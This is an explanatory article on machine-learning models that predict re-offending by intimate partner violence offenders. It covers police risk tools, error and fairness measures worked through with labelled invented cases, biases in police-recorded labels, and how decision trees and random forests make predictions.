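# Machine-learning prediction of re-offending by intimate partner violence offenders: accuracy, fairness and use in decisions

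## Intimate partner violence, risk assessment and the basic measures

Intimate partner violence is abuse by a current or former partner. It is often repeated, and police forces, courts and probation services in many countries try to estimate which abusers will be violent again. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built machine-learning models for this purpose. These computer programs find patterns in past cases with known outcomes and apply them to new cases. A model's output is a probability of further violence or a grade such as "high risk".

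Police and magistrates have to act on that estimate, usually quickly. An officer at the scene of an assault decides whether to arrest the suspect and what protection to arrange for the victim. If a prosecution follows, a magistrate decides whether to release the accused before trial, and on what conditions. Police and courts throughout England and Wales gained stronger powers on 25 November 2026. Police can issue an immediate protection notice, and a court can then order the abuser to leave a shared home, stay away from the victim, keep to a curfew or undergo treatment, according to the Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* (2026). Breaching an order carries up to five years in prison.

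Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence or Backlash?*, studied more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands of England. Officers were assigned to calls largely by chance, and some arrest more readily than others, so the researchers could separate the effect of an arrest from the seriousness of the case. An arrest cut domestic violence calls over the following year by 51%. But police cannot give every case the fullest response. Domestic abuse makes up about a fifth of all recorded crime, according to a police chiefs' figure in the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* (August 2025), and every arrest or order restricts a person who might never have been violent again.

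### Partner violence, domestic abuse and repetition

Domestic abuse is a wider category than partner violence. The British government's definition covers violence, threats and controlling or coercive behaviour between people aged 16 or over who are or have been partners or family members. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) report in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* that about a quarter of the cases British police handle under this definition involve relatives, and that most of those concern adolescents who are violent towards a parent. They fitted separate models for partners and for relatives because they expected the warning signs to differ. A result for domestic abuse in general may therefore not hold for partner violence.

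Re-offending, or recidivism, is a further offence by the same person against any victim, while revictimisation is a further offence against the same victim. A man who leaves one partner and then assaults another has re-offended, but his first partner has not been revictimised. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, counted both in 41,570 partner-violence incidents from a large British police force. Serious harm to the same victim followed within a year in 5.6% of cases, and serious harm by the same perpetrator to any victim followed in 7.1%, so about one re-offender in five had a new victim. Other researchers follow the dyad, a particular pair of abuser and victim. An officer planning protection for a woman mainly needs to know about revictimisation, while a court passing sentence may care as much about the man's next partner.

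### Three ways of assessing risk

Most police tools use structured professional judgement, in which an officer works through a short, fixed list of risk factors and then decides the risk level. The British example is DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence), a checklist of 27 questions that police have used since 2009. The officer asks the victim the questions at the scene or soon afterwards, including whether the incident caused an injury, whether she is very frightened and whether she has tried to separate in the past year. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. "High" means that serious harm could happen at any time, and "medium" means that it is unlikely unless circumstances change. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers, but the officer makes the final decision.

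The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) follows the same principle but suits a clinician or probation officer with a full case file. The assessor rates 20 items as absent, possibly present or present, then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high. The items include past breaches of no-contact orders, recent employment problems and attitudes that condone assault. Pham, Nunes and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Factor Structure of Intimate Partner Violence Risk* that most researchers who test SARA add up the ratings instead. Published accuracy figures for SARA therefore often describe a sum that practitioners do not formally use. B-SAFER is a 15-item version for police.

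Personal judgement lets an assessor consider factors that a checklist leaves out, but it also makes the result depend on the assessor. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, analysed 118,512 DASH forms from one English force and found that victims' recorded answers varied with the officer asking the questions. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for those about physical injury. Risk grades also vary widely between forces. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, cite a 2014 inspection in which 10 of 28 police forces graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high risk, while three graded over 80% as high risk.

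Supporters of structured judgement reply that its purpose is prevention. They argue that abuse is often a continuing course of control, so an officer should look for the pattern and manage the danger, and that a forecast of the next assault leaves most of this out. This is a fair point about planning a victim's safety. But a high grade also gets a victim intensive specialist help, and a grade used to ration help has to work as a forecast. British police chiefs decided in 2022 to move to a newer questionnaire, DARA, though 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC in 2025 still used DASH.

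An actuarial tool combines risk factors by a fixed rule instead of the assessor's judgement. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) has 13 items, each worth one point if present, and the assessor adds up the points. The items include an earlier domestic assault on police record, a past custodial sentence of 30 days or more, a threat to harm or kill, and the victim's concern about future assaults. *A brief actuarial assessment for the prediction of wife assault recidivism* (2004) describes how the items were chosen. Researchers identified 589 offenders from police records, followed them for almost five years on average, and used regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome, to pick the 13 items from a larger pool.

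An officer can score ODARA from police and court records, with or without interviewing the victim. If up to five items are unclear, the rules allow an adjusted total, as *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy* explains. A total is meaningful only when compared with other offenders' scores, so the comparison data must be kept up to date. The scoring has not changed, according to the Waypoint Centre's *The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment Training Program*, but in 2026 researchers published new Canadian norms with a higher median score and new recidivism estimates based on criminal charges within three years. ODARA's developers designed it for men who assault women, so its estimates cannot be assumed to apply to other couples.

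A trained model can assess risk from police records alone, without anyone at the scene answering questions. Grogger and colleagues used roughly 165,000 calls to Greater Manchester Police about heterosexual partners, training models on 90% of the pairs and testing them on the other 10%. One set of models used the DASH answers. Another used only existing police records of calls, crimes and violence over the previous two years that involved the suspect, the victim or the two together. A force could compute a score from these records while the caller is still on the line. Turner and colleagues (2022) added neighbourhood statistics, such as the level of deprivation. In both studies, the models outperformed officers' DASH grades.

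ODARA and trained models are both built from past cases. The Ontario team fitted ODARA once and reduced the result to points that an officer can add up. A trained model can give dozens of variables unequal weights, and a police force can refit it as new cases come in, but an officer can no longer check the arithmetic by hand. Officers still influence the model's predictions, because its data are whatever they wrote down. If its inputs include DASH answers, those answers carry the officer effect that Myhill and colleagues measured.

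### Decisions that a score may feed

A false positive is a case predicted to be dangerous in which no recorded violence followed, and a false negative is a case predicted to be safe in which violence followed. The harm from each error, and who suffers it, depend on the decision being made.

| Decision | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of an emergency call | A patrol hurries to one address while another caller waits | Police arrive late to an attack |
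| Priority of an investigation | Detectives spend time that another case needed | The suspect stays free while the file sits in a queue |
| Protection for the victim | Overstretched services do unnecessary work | The victim meets the next attack without help |
| Bail | An accused person who would have done no harm loses liberty, home or work before any conviction | The accused goes back and attacks the victim |
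| Sentencing | The offender serves extra time for violence that would not have happened | The offender is free to attack the same partner or a new one |
| Supervision | The offender lives under needless checks, and probation staff have less time for others | Nobody notices the signs of renewed abuse |
| Treatment | A place goes to someone who did not need it | An offender who needed intensive work gets little or none |

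Some of these uses exist and others are proposals. In several English forces, domestic abuse specialists already sit in emergency control rooms, where they review risk assessments and advise officers on their way to a call. The Home Office promises in *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025) to extend this to all of England and Wales. Grogger and colleagues suggest using a model at this stage to rank incoming calls by a score based on criminal histories, with a more sensitive questionnaire later separating the dangerous cases from the false alarms. The CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, repeated the proposal in September 2025. It also reported that a 10% longer response time lowers the chance that police detect a crime by 4.6 percentage points, so answering calls in the wrong order can mean losing evidence. For the next stage, *Prioritizing Police Investigations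 of Intimate Partner Violence Using Actuarial Risk Assessment* tests a way of ranking cases that needs only the records that police in a large US city already hold.

A high DASH grade leads to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where police and other services draw up a joint plan to protect the victim and manage the perpetrator's behaviour. After conviction, risk scores help decide how intensive supervision and treatment should be. Pham and colleagues cite considerable evidence that both do most good when their intensity matches the offender's risk, so overestimating or underestimating that risk misdirects effort.

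For victim protection, Turner and colleagues (2022) judge a miss much more serious than a false alarm, because a false alarm creates some work for the services but takes away nobody's liberty. That argument does not apply to bail, where a false alarm can keep an unconvicted person in custody. The same score may therefore be accurate enough to decide who gets a follow-up visit but far too inaccurate to decide who stays in a cell. Errors are also hard to count, because an officer who predicts violence may then prevent it. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) focuses on this problem.

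### Measuring errors in 1,000 invented cases

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome occurs. If police attend 1,000 partner-violence incidents and further violence follows in 118 of them within a year, the base rate is 11.8%. Grogger and colleagues found this rate in their Manchester test cases, where the outcome was a further report of violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people.

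Suppose also that a model flags 280 of the 1,000 cases as dangerous, and that violence follows in 70 of those. A confusion matrix is a table that counts cases by predicted and actual outcome.

| | Predicted dangerous | Predicted safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence followed | 70 (true positives) | 48 (false negatives) | 118 |
| No recorded violence followed | 210 (false positives) | 672 (true negatives) | 882 |
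| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The table's rows separate cases by whether violence later occurred. The true positive rate is the share of cases with later violence that the model flagged, here 70 of 118 (59.3%). The false positive rate is the share of cases without later violence that it flagged, here 210 of 882 (23.8%).

An officer on the night knows the prediction but not the outcome, so the measures down the columns start from the prediction. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted violence followed (70 of 280, or 25%). The negative prediction error is the share of cases predicted safe in which violence followed (48 of 720, or 6.7%).

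Row and column percentages are easy to confuse. The model wrongly flags 210 harmless cases, which make up fewer than a quarter of all harmless cases but three-quarters of all flagged cases. Most flags are wrong because there are over seven times as many harmless cases as violent ones, so a modest share of the harmless group outnumbers a large share of the violent group.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is a poor guide here. The model is right in 70 plus 672 of 1,000 cases, which makes it 74.2% accurate. Predicting "no violence" for everyone would be right in 882 cases, making it 88.2% accurate, 14 points better than the model. Yet that prediction is useless, because it misses all 118 violent cases, has a true positive rate of zero, and gives an officer no reason to protect one victim ahead of another. Grogger and colleagues nonetheless use it as a benchmark, and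 the officers' DASH grades in their data were less accurate still.

The 280 flags depend on a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of the 118 cases with later violence but raise more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random case with later violence ranks above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented cases form 118 × 882 = 104,076 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.75 ranks the violent case higher in 78,057 of them. A yes-or-no flag also has an AUC if each tie counts as half. The flags in the table have an AUC of 0.68, because all 280 flagged cases tie with one another and so do the 720 others. Such ties are one reason why a three-level police grade is at a disadvantage in AUC against a model that gives every case its own probability.

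A model can rank cases well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases with a predicted risk of 3%, for example, violence should follow in about 3%. If the predicted probabilities for the 280 flagged cases average 25%, they match the observed frequency, because violence followed in 70 of those cases. Halving every probability would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but an officer who relied on the probabilities would think the danger half as great as it is.

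Only some of these measures depend on the base rate. Turner and colleagues (2022) counted only serious harm to the same victim, which followed in 3.6% of their partner cases. Suppose that the invented model keeps its true and false positive rates but is applied to 1,000 cases with that lower base rate, so that violence follows in 36. It would correctly flag about 21 of them and falsely flag about 230 other cases. The positive predictive value would drop from 25% to about 8.5%, and the negative prediction error would drop from 6.7% to about 2%. The first change makes the model look much worse and the second makes it look much better, although its ability to tell cases apart has not changed.

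## What counts as re-offending in the data

A model that predicts partner violence learns from a label, the outcome recorded in a police or court file for each past case. A case is labelled as re-offending only if someone told the police about new violence, an officer wrote a report, and the researchers could match that report to the earlier incident. If any of these steps fails, the case enters the training data as "no re-offending", and the model learns to give similar cases a low score. Testing does not expose the mistake, because researchers test the predictions against the same files.

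### Choosing a label

Some researchers count only arrests. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, used over 28,000 cases from the Philadelphia area. An arraignment is a hearing soon after arrest at which a magistrate reads the charges and decides whether to release the accused. Of the people released, police arrested about 20% for a new domestic violence offence within two years. The researchers concede that this label misses many incidents, since police must hear of an incident, decide that it was a crime and find the offender before they can make an arrest. They chose it because arrests lead to arraignments and because there were no data on the missed incidents to train a model on. Their cases cover all domestic violence, including, for example, a fight between a man and his adult son.

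In Manchester, Grogger and colleagues counted reports of violence with injury or sexual offences, whether or not an arrest followed. Violence with injury combines the English offences of grievous bodily harm, which includes permanent disability and compound fractures, and actual bodily harm, which ranges from broken noses down to grazes and black eyes. A slap or punch that leaves no mark is common assault and does not count. The researchers included actual bodily harm because they considered grievous bodily harm alone too restrictive a measure, and because it made up only about 1% of cases, which they thought too few to forecast.

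Turner and colleagues (2022) counted a violent or sexual crime against the same victim within a year if it scored at least as high as assault with injury on an official severity score, which weights each offence by its typical sentence. Hilton and Radatz (2024) used a much broader definition, counting any new police report of partner violence over two years among 448 people whom a US city police force had identified as perpetrators.

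| Study | Cases | What counts | Period | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and Radatz | Partner violence | Any new police report of partner violence | Two years | 33% |
| Berk and colleagues | All domestic violence | Arrest for domestic violence | Two years | About 20% |
| Grogger and colleagues | Heterosexual partners | Reported injury or sexual offence | One year | 11.8% |
| Turner and colleagues | Partners | Any new domestic abuse incident | One year | 22.5% |
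| Turner and colleagues | Partners | Serious-harm crime | One year | 3.6% |
| Turner and colleagues | Relatives | Any new domestic abuse incident | One year | 11.5% |
| Turner and colleagues | Relatives | Serious-harm crime | One year | 1.1% |

The two partner rates from Turner and colleagues are the most directly comparable because they describe the same couples over the same year. In 1,000 such cases, police would record a new incident in 225 and a serious-harm crime in 36. If only serious-harm crimes count as re-offending, the other 189 couples are labelled "no re-offending", although police had dealt with the victim's abuse again. A model's flag on one of those couples then counts as a false positive. That is appropriate for a police force that wants to prevent serious injury, but for a service that supports victims of continuing abuse, the flag was correct.

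Similar labels can also give different rates. Grogger and colleagues, using Manchester data, and Turner and colleagues both looked for injury or sexual offences between partners within a year, yet one base rate is more than three times the other. Part of the gap comes from how they counted cases. Grogger and colleagues included every call, so a couple with ten calls appears ten times, while Turner and colleagues drew one incident at random for each couple. Including every call raises the base rate because couples who call often are at higher risk. In Manchester, recorded violence followed 6.7% of first calls and 10.7% of second calls, and the rate kept rising after that. Grogger and colleagues also counted an attack by either partner on the other, while Turner and colleagues required the same victim. The two police forces may also record injuries differently, and the published figures are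 not enough to separate these causes.

### Violence that leaves no record

Unreported abuse is probably the largest gap in the data. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of victims had not reported domestic abuse to the police. The share of repeat violence missing from a model's label is probably lower, though police files don't show by how much. The survey covers all victims, whereas every victim in a police dataset has come to police attention at least once, and victims are more likely to report serious attacks.

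Unreported violence can lower a model's measured positive predictive value without changing its true positive rate. Suppose that violence recurs in 100 of 1,000 couples, and that a model flags 200 couples, including 60 of those 100. Its positive predictive value is 30% and its true positive rate is 60%. Now suppose that only half of the victims report the new violence, and that reporting is unrelated to the model's score. The data then contain 50 violent cases, 30 of them flagged. The true positive rate is still 60%, but the measured positive predictive value falls to 15%, because half of the correct flags are counted as false alarms. The measured base rate also halves, so a model perfectly calibrated to the records will give probabilities half as high as they should be.

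Reporting is probably uneven. Turner and colleagues note that the tendency to report abuse varies with wealth, ethnicity and many personal circumstances. If victims in one district usually call the police and victims in another rarely do, a model trained on reports will rate the second district as safer. In the data, a victim who has given up on the police looks the same as one whose partner has stopped hitting her.

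Coercive control is mostly missing from the label even when the victim calls the police. This pattern of domination through threats, surveillance, isolation or control of money need not involve any injury. Turner and colleagues cite research that ranks it as the form of abuse with the highest risk of serious harm, and add that frontline officers mostly fail to recognise it. Their label contains only violent and sexual crimes, and Grogger and colleagues found no large-scale data on other kinds of serious harm. A low score from either model is therefore weak evidence about whether a man is controlling his partner.

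Other cases are missing because of how police keep records. The Manchester data come from one force, so the researchers may miss an assault on the same woman in another police area. Spain's national VioGén system should reduce this problem. English and Welsh law has no single offence of domestic abuse, so officers have to mark an incident as domestic by hand, and forces do this inconsistently, according to *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025). In the United States, only 15% of the people in Berk and colleagues' cases had a prior charge for domestic violence. Berk and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because they suspect that prosecutors charged a substantial share of earlier domestic violence as other crimes.

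Blank fields cause further losses. Turner and colleagues could use only the 84% of incidents that had identifiers for both people, their relationship, a link to any charges and an officer's risk grade. The 2025 study used 14,119 of the 19,013 incidents supplied by one British force, or 74%. The researchers removed records with no relationship type or no usable notes, and others in which the recorded relationship, such as "acquaintance", did not fit the legal definition of domestic abuse. The relationship field determines whether a case counts as partner violence.

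The same team tried to recover the relationship from the officers' free-text notes, which average 46 words. They trained two models to sort incidents into current partner, ex-partner and family, and compared them with a simple keyword search. On average, the trained models raised the positive predictive value by 11 percentage points and the true positive rate by 16. They were least accurate on current partners. The researchers then had the models leave low-confidence incidents unclassified, which reduced errors but left more records unfilled. A police force could use this method to fill in missing relationships in old records, but a recidivism model trained on those records would learn partly from another model's predictions.

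Officers left the victim's ethnicity blank in about a third of the cases in Turner and colleagues' data. Among partner cases, serious harm followed in 2.2% of those with no ethnicity recorded, compared with 3.5% to 4.4% where officers had recorded one. The researchers suggest that officers may skip the field when a case seems minor. If so, the recorded rate of serious harm is too high for every ethnic group, and may be more inflated for some groups than for others, which weakens any comparison of error rates between groups.

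Gaps in the files also affect the predictors, the facts about each case that go into a model. *Before the First Charge* (Wells, Fyie and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,846 men in Calgary whom police had charged for the first time with violence against a female partner. Of these men, 39% had no earlier contact with the police, and another 32% had come to attention only through domestic calls that led to no charge. A history built from charges would therefore have been blank for 71% of the men. A history built from domestic calls would have been blank for 47%, made up of the 39% with no police contact and 8% who had earlier criminal charges but no such calls. The victim was injured in 70% of the incidents. Because all the men were facing a first domestic violence charge, they had shorter records than a typical group of offenders, but a model that relies on police history still has little to separate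 one such man from another.

### How policing enters the label and the predictors

Whether an assault ends in arrest depends on the police as well as on the offender. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied this using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Their data cover all violent crime, not only partner violence, and each incident has one offender and one victim. The records draw on victims' reports and give the offender's race whether or not an arrest followed, so the researchers could compare the people described as offenders with the people arrested.

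Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery and aggravated assault and small for murder and rape. These arrest rates run against the common expectation that arrest data exaggerate offending by Black people. Most of the gap came from differences between police forces. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to arrest, and 89% of recorded offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

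If a man in Memphis and a man in Nashville each commit one more assault that the police hear about, the man in Nashville is, at these rates, twice as likely to be labelled "re-arrested". A model trained on arrests across Tennessee will therefore tend to underestimate the danger from men like the one in Memphis. Most recorded violence is between people of the same race, so many of the victims left with too little protection would be Black.

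Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders: police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some police forces may also leave incidents without an arrest out of the database, which would create false differences in arrest rates. Some US jurisdictions require officers to make an arrest when someone reports partner violence, so an arrest label there reflects reported assaults more closely than it does where officers have discretion.

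Other researchers conclude that arrests overstate re-offending by Black people. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reanalyses data on COMPAS, a risk score used in Broward County, Florida. It reports a gap in recorded recidivism of 12% to 19%, depending on the method, between Black and otherwise similar white people. The researchers call this a strong indication of bias in arrests, though not proof. If the two groups differed in some way that the data do not record, part of the gap could reflect a real difference in re-offending.

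Both findings can be true, because police discover different crimes in different ways. Fogliato and colleagues point out that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which officers find by looking for them. Police usually learn of partner violence through a call, so the results for reported violence are a better guide to bias in the partner violence label. Bias in drug and traffic arrests may still enter a model through its predictors. Berk and colleagues found that the total number of prior charges, including drug and traffic charges, was among their six strongest predictors. A model may thus overstate a man's criminal history because police stopped him often. It may also understate his later violence if police seldom make arrests where he lives.

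The British data carry a similar risk. Turner and colleagues relied heavily on past charges, and cite figures showing that police in England and Wales were 9.5 times more likely to stop and search Black people than White people. Using only serious charges might be fairer, since police have less discretion over serious crime. But few abusers have such charges, and counts of all charges predicted better. That gain in accuracy is hard to interpret, because heavy policing may give some men both longer records and more recorded re-offending, which would make the model look more accurate.

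### Victims recorded as aggressors

Police sometimes name the wrong person as the abuser. The best figures come from the Australian state of Victoria, where police reviewed a sample of incidents from 2020 in which officers had named a woman as the aggressor. They concluded that officers had misidentified 12% of the women, and they classed a further 35.2% of cases as borderline, according to *Acknowledging the complexity of the family violence incidents police attend*, by the state's independent Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor.

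Officers named a woman as the aggressor in 22,787 family violence incidents that year. The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor's *Monitoring Victoria's Family Violence Reforms* (2021) estimates that at least 2,279 of these were mistakes, using a slightly lower error rate of 10%. Police had recorded 58.7% of the women named as aggressors as victims within the previous five years, compared with 26.7% of the men. Nearly 80% of the Aboriginal women named as aggressors had such a record. An earlier record as a victim does not prove a mistake, because a person can be both victim and abuser. But 31.3% of the women had been recorded as victims of the person they were now accused of abusing.

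The Monitor describes several ways in which police can mistake a victim for the aggressor. A victim may have hit back in self-defence, or she may be angry or distressed when officers arrive while her partner is calm. Some abusers call the police first, or apply for a court order, to turn the system against the victim. The police database has no reliable way to amend the mistaken entry, which may influence how officers respond the next time. In November 2025 the Victorian government introduced a bill that would require police and courts to examine set risk factors before issuing protective notices and orders, according to a government reply published in Rachel Payne's *Misidentification of family violence aggressors*.

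When police record a victim as the aggressor, the effect on a model depends on the label. Suppose police record a man as having beaten his partner, then record her as the aggressor in a second assault. Turner and colleagues looked for later incidents with the same victim, so their method would miss the second assault. The Manchester method would still count it if it caused an injury, because that method accepts the same two people in either role. Under an arrest label, the man would not count as re-offending, and the woman would count as an offender if police arrested her.

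When police wrongly record a woman as an abuser, that entry can become a predictor. In the British models, a victim's own history as a recorded abuser raises the couple's predicted risk, and in the Manchester model it was among the strongest predictors of further violence. The false entry may help her when police use the score to protect her, because it gives her case higher priority, but it makes her look dangerous when a court uses a score to decide on her release.

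### Asking victims instead of the police

Researchers can avoid relying on police records by asking victims what happened. A German team did this for Lizzy, a risk assessment tool described in *Beyond physical violence* (*European Journal of Criminology*, 2026). In July 2023 the team surveyed 3,878 women from a commercial online panel, weighted to match the German population. Of these, 1,400 reported physical, emotional, financial or digital abuse by a partner in the past year. Three months later, 1,065 of the 1,400 answered a second survey, and 232 reported at least one act of physical abuse since the first. The team reports this as 16.6% of the 1,400 women; it is 21.8% of those who answered both surveys.

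The team compared four kinds of model, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability, performed best. It used six questions: whether a partner had thrown something at the woman, pushed or grabbed her, threatened to harm someone close to her, forced her to spend money, sent her threats, or checked her emails or call logs. Its AUC was 0.85. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged 64% of the women who later reported physical abuse and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. The AUC was still 0.78 with only the non-physical questions, which matters because a victim may admit that her partner reads her messages before admitting that he hits her.

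The label includes much abuse that police never hear about, but it has gaps. The team left out sexual abuse, fearing that questions about it would discourage women from answering. About a quarter of the abused women did not return for the second survey, and a woman whose partner checks her phone may be among the least able to answer questions about him online. Limits on data collection in Germany also kept the team from recording ethnicity, so nobody can yet compare Lizzy's errors between ethnic groups.

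The team reports an AUC more than 0.20 higher than those of conventional tools, but the comparison is not valid because AUC depends on how much the cases differ from one another. Lizzy's sample mixes women whose partners regularly attacked them with women who had suffered no physical violence, two groups that are easy to tell apart. In a police dataset, almost every case begins with an incident serious enough for someone to call, so the cases differ less and are harder to rank.

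Lizzy predicts any physical act, down to a push, within three months, while the British models predict recorded injury or serious crime within a year. Lizzy's predictors and outcome also come from the same woman's answers to similar questions, so her way of answering raises the agreement between them. A police model predicts what a different officer will record months later. The team also appears to have chosen Lizzy's questions using the whole sample before testing the model on parts of it, which tends to make the result look slightly better than it is.

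A fair comparison would need both labels for the same women: their own accounts of the following year and the police file for that year. Researchers could then see which model better predicts the violence the women describe, and how much of that violence reached the police.

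## How decision trees, random forests and neural networks make the prediction

To train a model, a police force starts with a table of past cases, one per row. The columns hold facts that officers knew at the time, such as the number of earlier calls involving the couple, and a final column holds the label. An algorithm then searches for a rule that links the facts to the label. Part of that rule will reflect chance patterns in those cases, a problem known as overfitting, so researchers need to test it on cases that were not used to build it.

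### One split in a decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The algorithm starts with all the cases in one group, tries every question the data allow, and keeps the one that best separates re-offenders from the others. It repeats this search within each new group until the groups become too small or the tree reaches a size the researchers have set. The final groups are called leaves. To make a prediction for a new case, the tree sorts it into a leaf and normally predicts the majority outcome among the past cases there.

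Many programs measure separation with the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the cases re-offended, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

A group's Gini impurity is the chance that two cases picked at random from it had different outcomes, if the first is put back before the second is picked. A group with only one outcome has an impurity of 0, and a group split evenly between two outcomes has the maximum of 0.5.

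Take again 1,000 invented cases with 118 re-offenders, and suppose that the algorithm tries the question "Were there three or more earlier calls?"

| Group | Cases | Re-offenders | Share | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% | 0.208 |
| Three or more earlier calls | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.375 |
| Fewer calls | 800 | 68 | 8.5% | 0.156 |

The algorithm weights the impurity of each new group by its size, which gives 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.156 = 0.199, down from 0.208 before the split. The group with many calls is more mixed than the original 1,000 cases, because its re-offending rate of 25% is closer to 50% than the original 11.8%. The whole reduction therefore comes from the other 800 cases, which are slightly more uniform than the original group. The reduction is small, but this is a good split by the standards of such data. A question that divided the cases into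 two groups of 500, with 65 and 53 re-offenders, would lower impurity only from 0.2082 to 0.2079.

Yet both leaves predict "no re-offending", because most people in each leaf did not re-offend (150 of the 200 with many calls and 732 of the 800 others). A tree with this one split therefore makes the same predictions as assuming that no one will re-offend, and it misses all 118 re-offenders. More splits change the predictions only if they isolate a group in which more than half re-offend. With a base rate of 11.8%, such groups are few and small, so a model left at its default settings predicts little or no re-offending.

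The split still separates higher-risk from lower-risk cases, with a risk of 25% in one leaf and 8.5% in the other. An officer who flagged every case with a risk above 20% would catch 50 of the 118 re-offenders and raise 150 false alarms. Counting each miss as five false alarms would flag the same cases, because missing those 50 re-offenders would count as 250 false alarms, more than the 150 raised by flagging them.

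### Trees short enough to use at the scene

Berk, Sorenson and He (2004), in *Developing a Practical Forecasting Screener for Domestic Violence Incidents*, built a decision tree for sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County, who wanted about five questions that they could ask and score on the spot. Deputies asked households about 30 questions during domestic violence calls, and the researchers checked for new calls to the same household within three months. The researchers had planned for 1,500 households, but deputies cooperated unevenly and returned forms for 671, of which 516 were complete. Nobody knows how the deputies chose which households to include. Of the 516 households, 109 (21%) had a new call.

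The sheriff's department regarded a miss as much worse than a false alarm, so the researchers gave one miss the same weight as five false alarms. The resulting tree uses only four of the 30 questions and has five leaves.

| Leaf | Households | Called again | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three earlier police calls | 50 | 23 (46%) | New call |
| Three or fewer calls; perpetrator does not destroy property when angry | 197 | 27 (14%) | No call |
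| Three or fewer calls; destroys property; unemployed | 159 | 40 (25%) | New call |
| Three or fewer calls; destroys property; employed; has threatened to kill | 44 | 9 (20%) | New call |
| Three or fewer calls; destroys property; employed; no such threat | 66 | 10 (15%) | No call |

No leaf had a majority of households that called again, so without the weighting the tree would have predicted "no call" for every household. With the weighting, it correctly flagged 72 of the 109 households that called again and wrongly flagged 181 of the 407 that did not.

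A deputy can follow such a tree without a computer and explain to a supervisor why it flagged a household. But a small change in the data can change a prediction. If two of the nine households in the fourth leaf had not called again, the prediction for that leaf would have been "no call". In Los Angeles, Berk and colleagues found that a tree starting from the number of arrests performed about as well as one starting from the number of calls, because the two are correlated. The questions in a tree are one workable choice among several, and the researchers warn against treating them as causes of violence.

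In *A Decision Tree Approach to Predicting Recidivism in Domestic Violence*, Wijenayake, Graham and Christen (2018) tested how much accuracy is lost by using a short decision tree. They used court records of 14,776 people in New South Wales, Australia, convicted of domestic violence, which they define as violence between current or former partners. Of these people, 8% committed another such offence within two years. The researchers grew a tree using all 11 features in the records, then repeatedly dropped the least useful feature and grew a new tree until only one feature remained.

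Wijenayake and colleagues prefer a tree with four leaves that uses three features: earlier prison sentences, earlier convictions of any kind, and court-ordered bonds in the past five years. Its AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a logistic regression that other researchers had fitted to the same records. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the tree's improvement over guessing is more than a quarter smaller than the regression's, although Wijenayake and colleagues consider the two results comparable.

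In the same study, trees with thousands of branching points reached an AUC of about 0.9, but this result does not hold up. To give the rare re-offenders more weight in training, the researchers copied each re-offender's record about 11 times before dividing the records into a training set and a test set. Nearly every re-offender in the test set therefore had an identical copy in the training set. A tree that large can memorise individual records, so it identified re-offenders from their copies in the training set. The researchers suspected overfitting in these trees. The AUC of 0.64 for the four-leaf tree is far more believable, because a tree that small cannot memorise individual records.

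### Random forests and boosted trees

A single tree changes easily when the data change a little. A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees on slightly different data and combining them:

1. The algorithm draws a new sample of 1,000 cases from the original 1,000, putting each case back after drawing it. Some cases appear several times, and on average about 368 do not appear at all.
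2. It grows a tree on this sample, but at each split it considers only a few randomly chosen predictors.
3. It repeats both steps, often 500 or 1,000 times.
4. Each tree votes on a new case, and the forest predicts the outcome with the most votes.

Without the random choice of predictors, most trees would begin with the same strong predictor and make the same mistakes. When the trees differ, many of their errors cancel out. Each tree's sample also leaves out some cases, so researchers can test the forest by predicting each case's outcome with only the trees that never used it.

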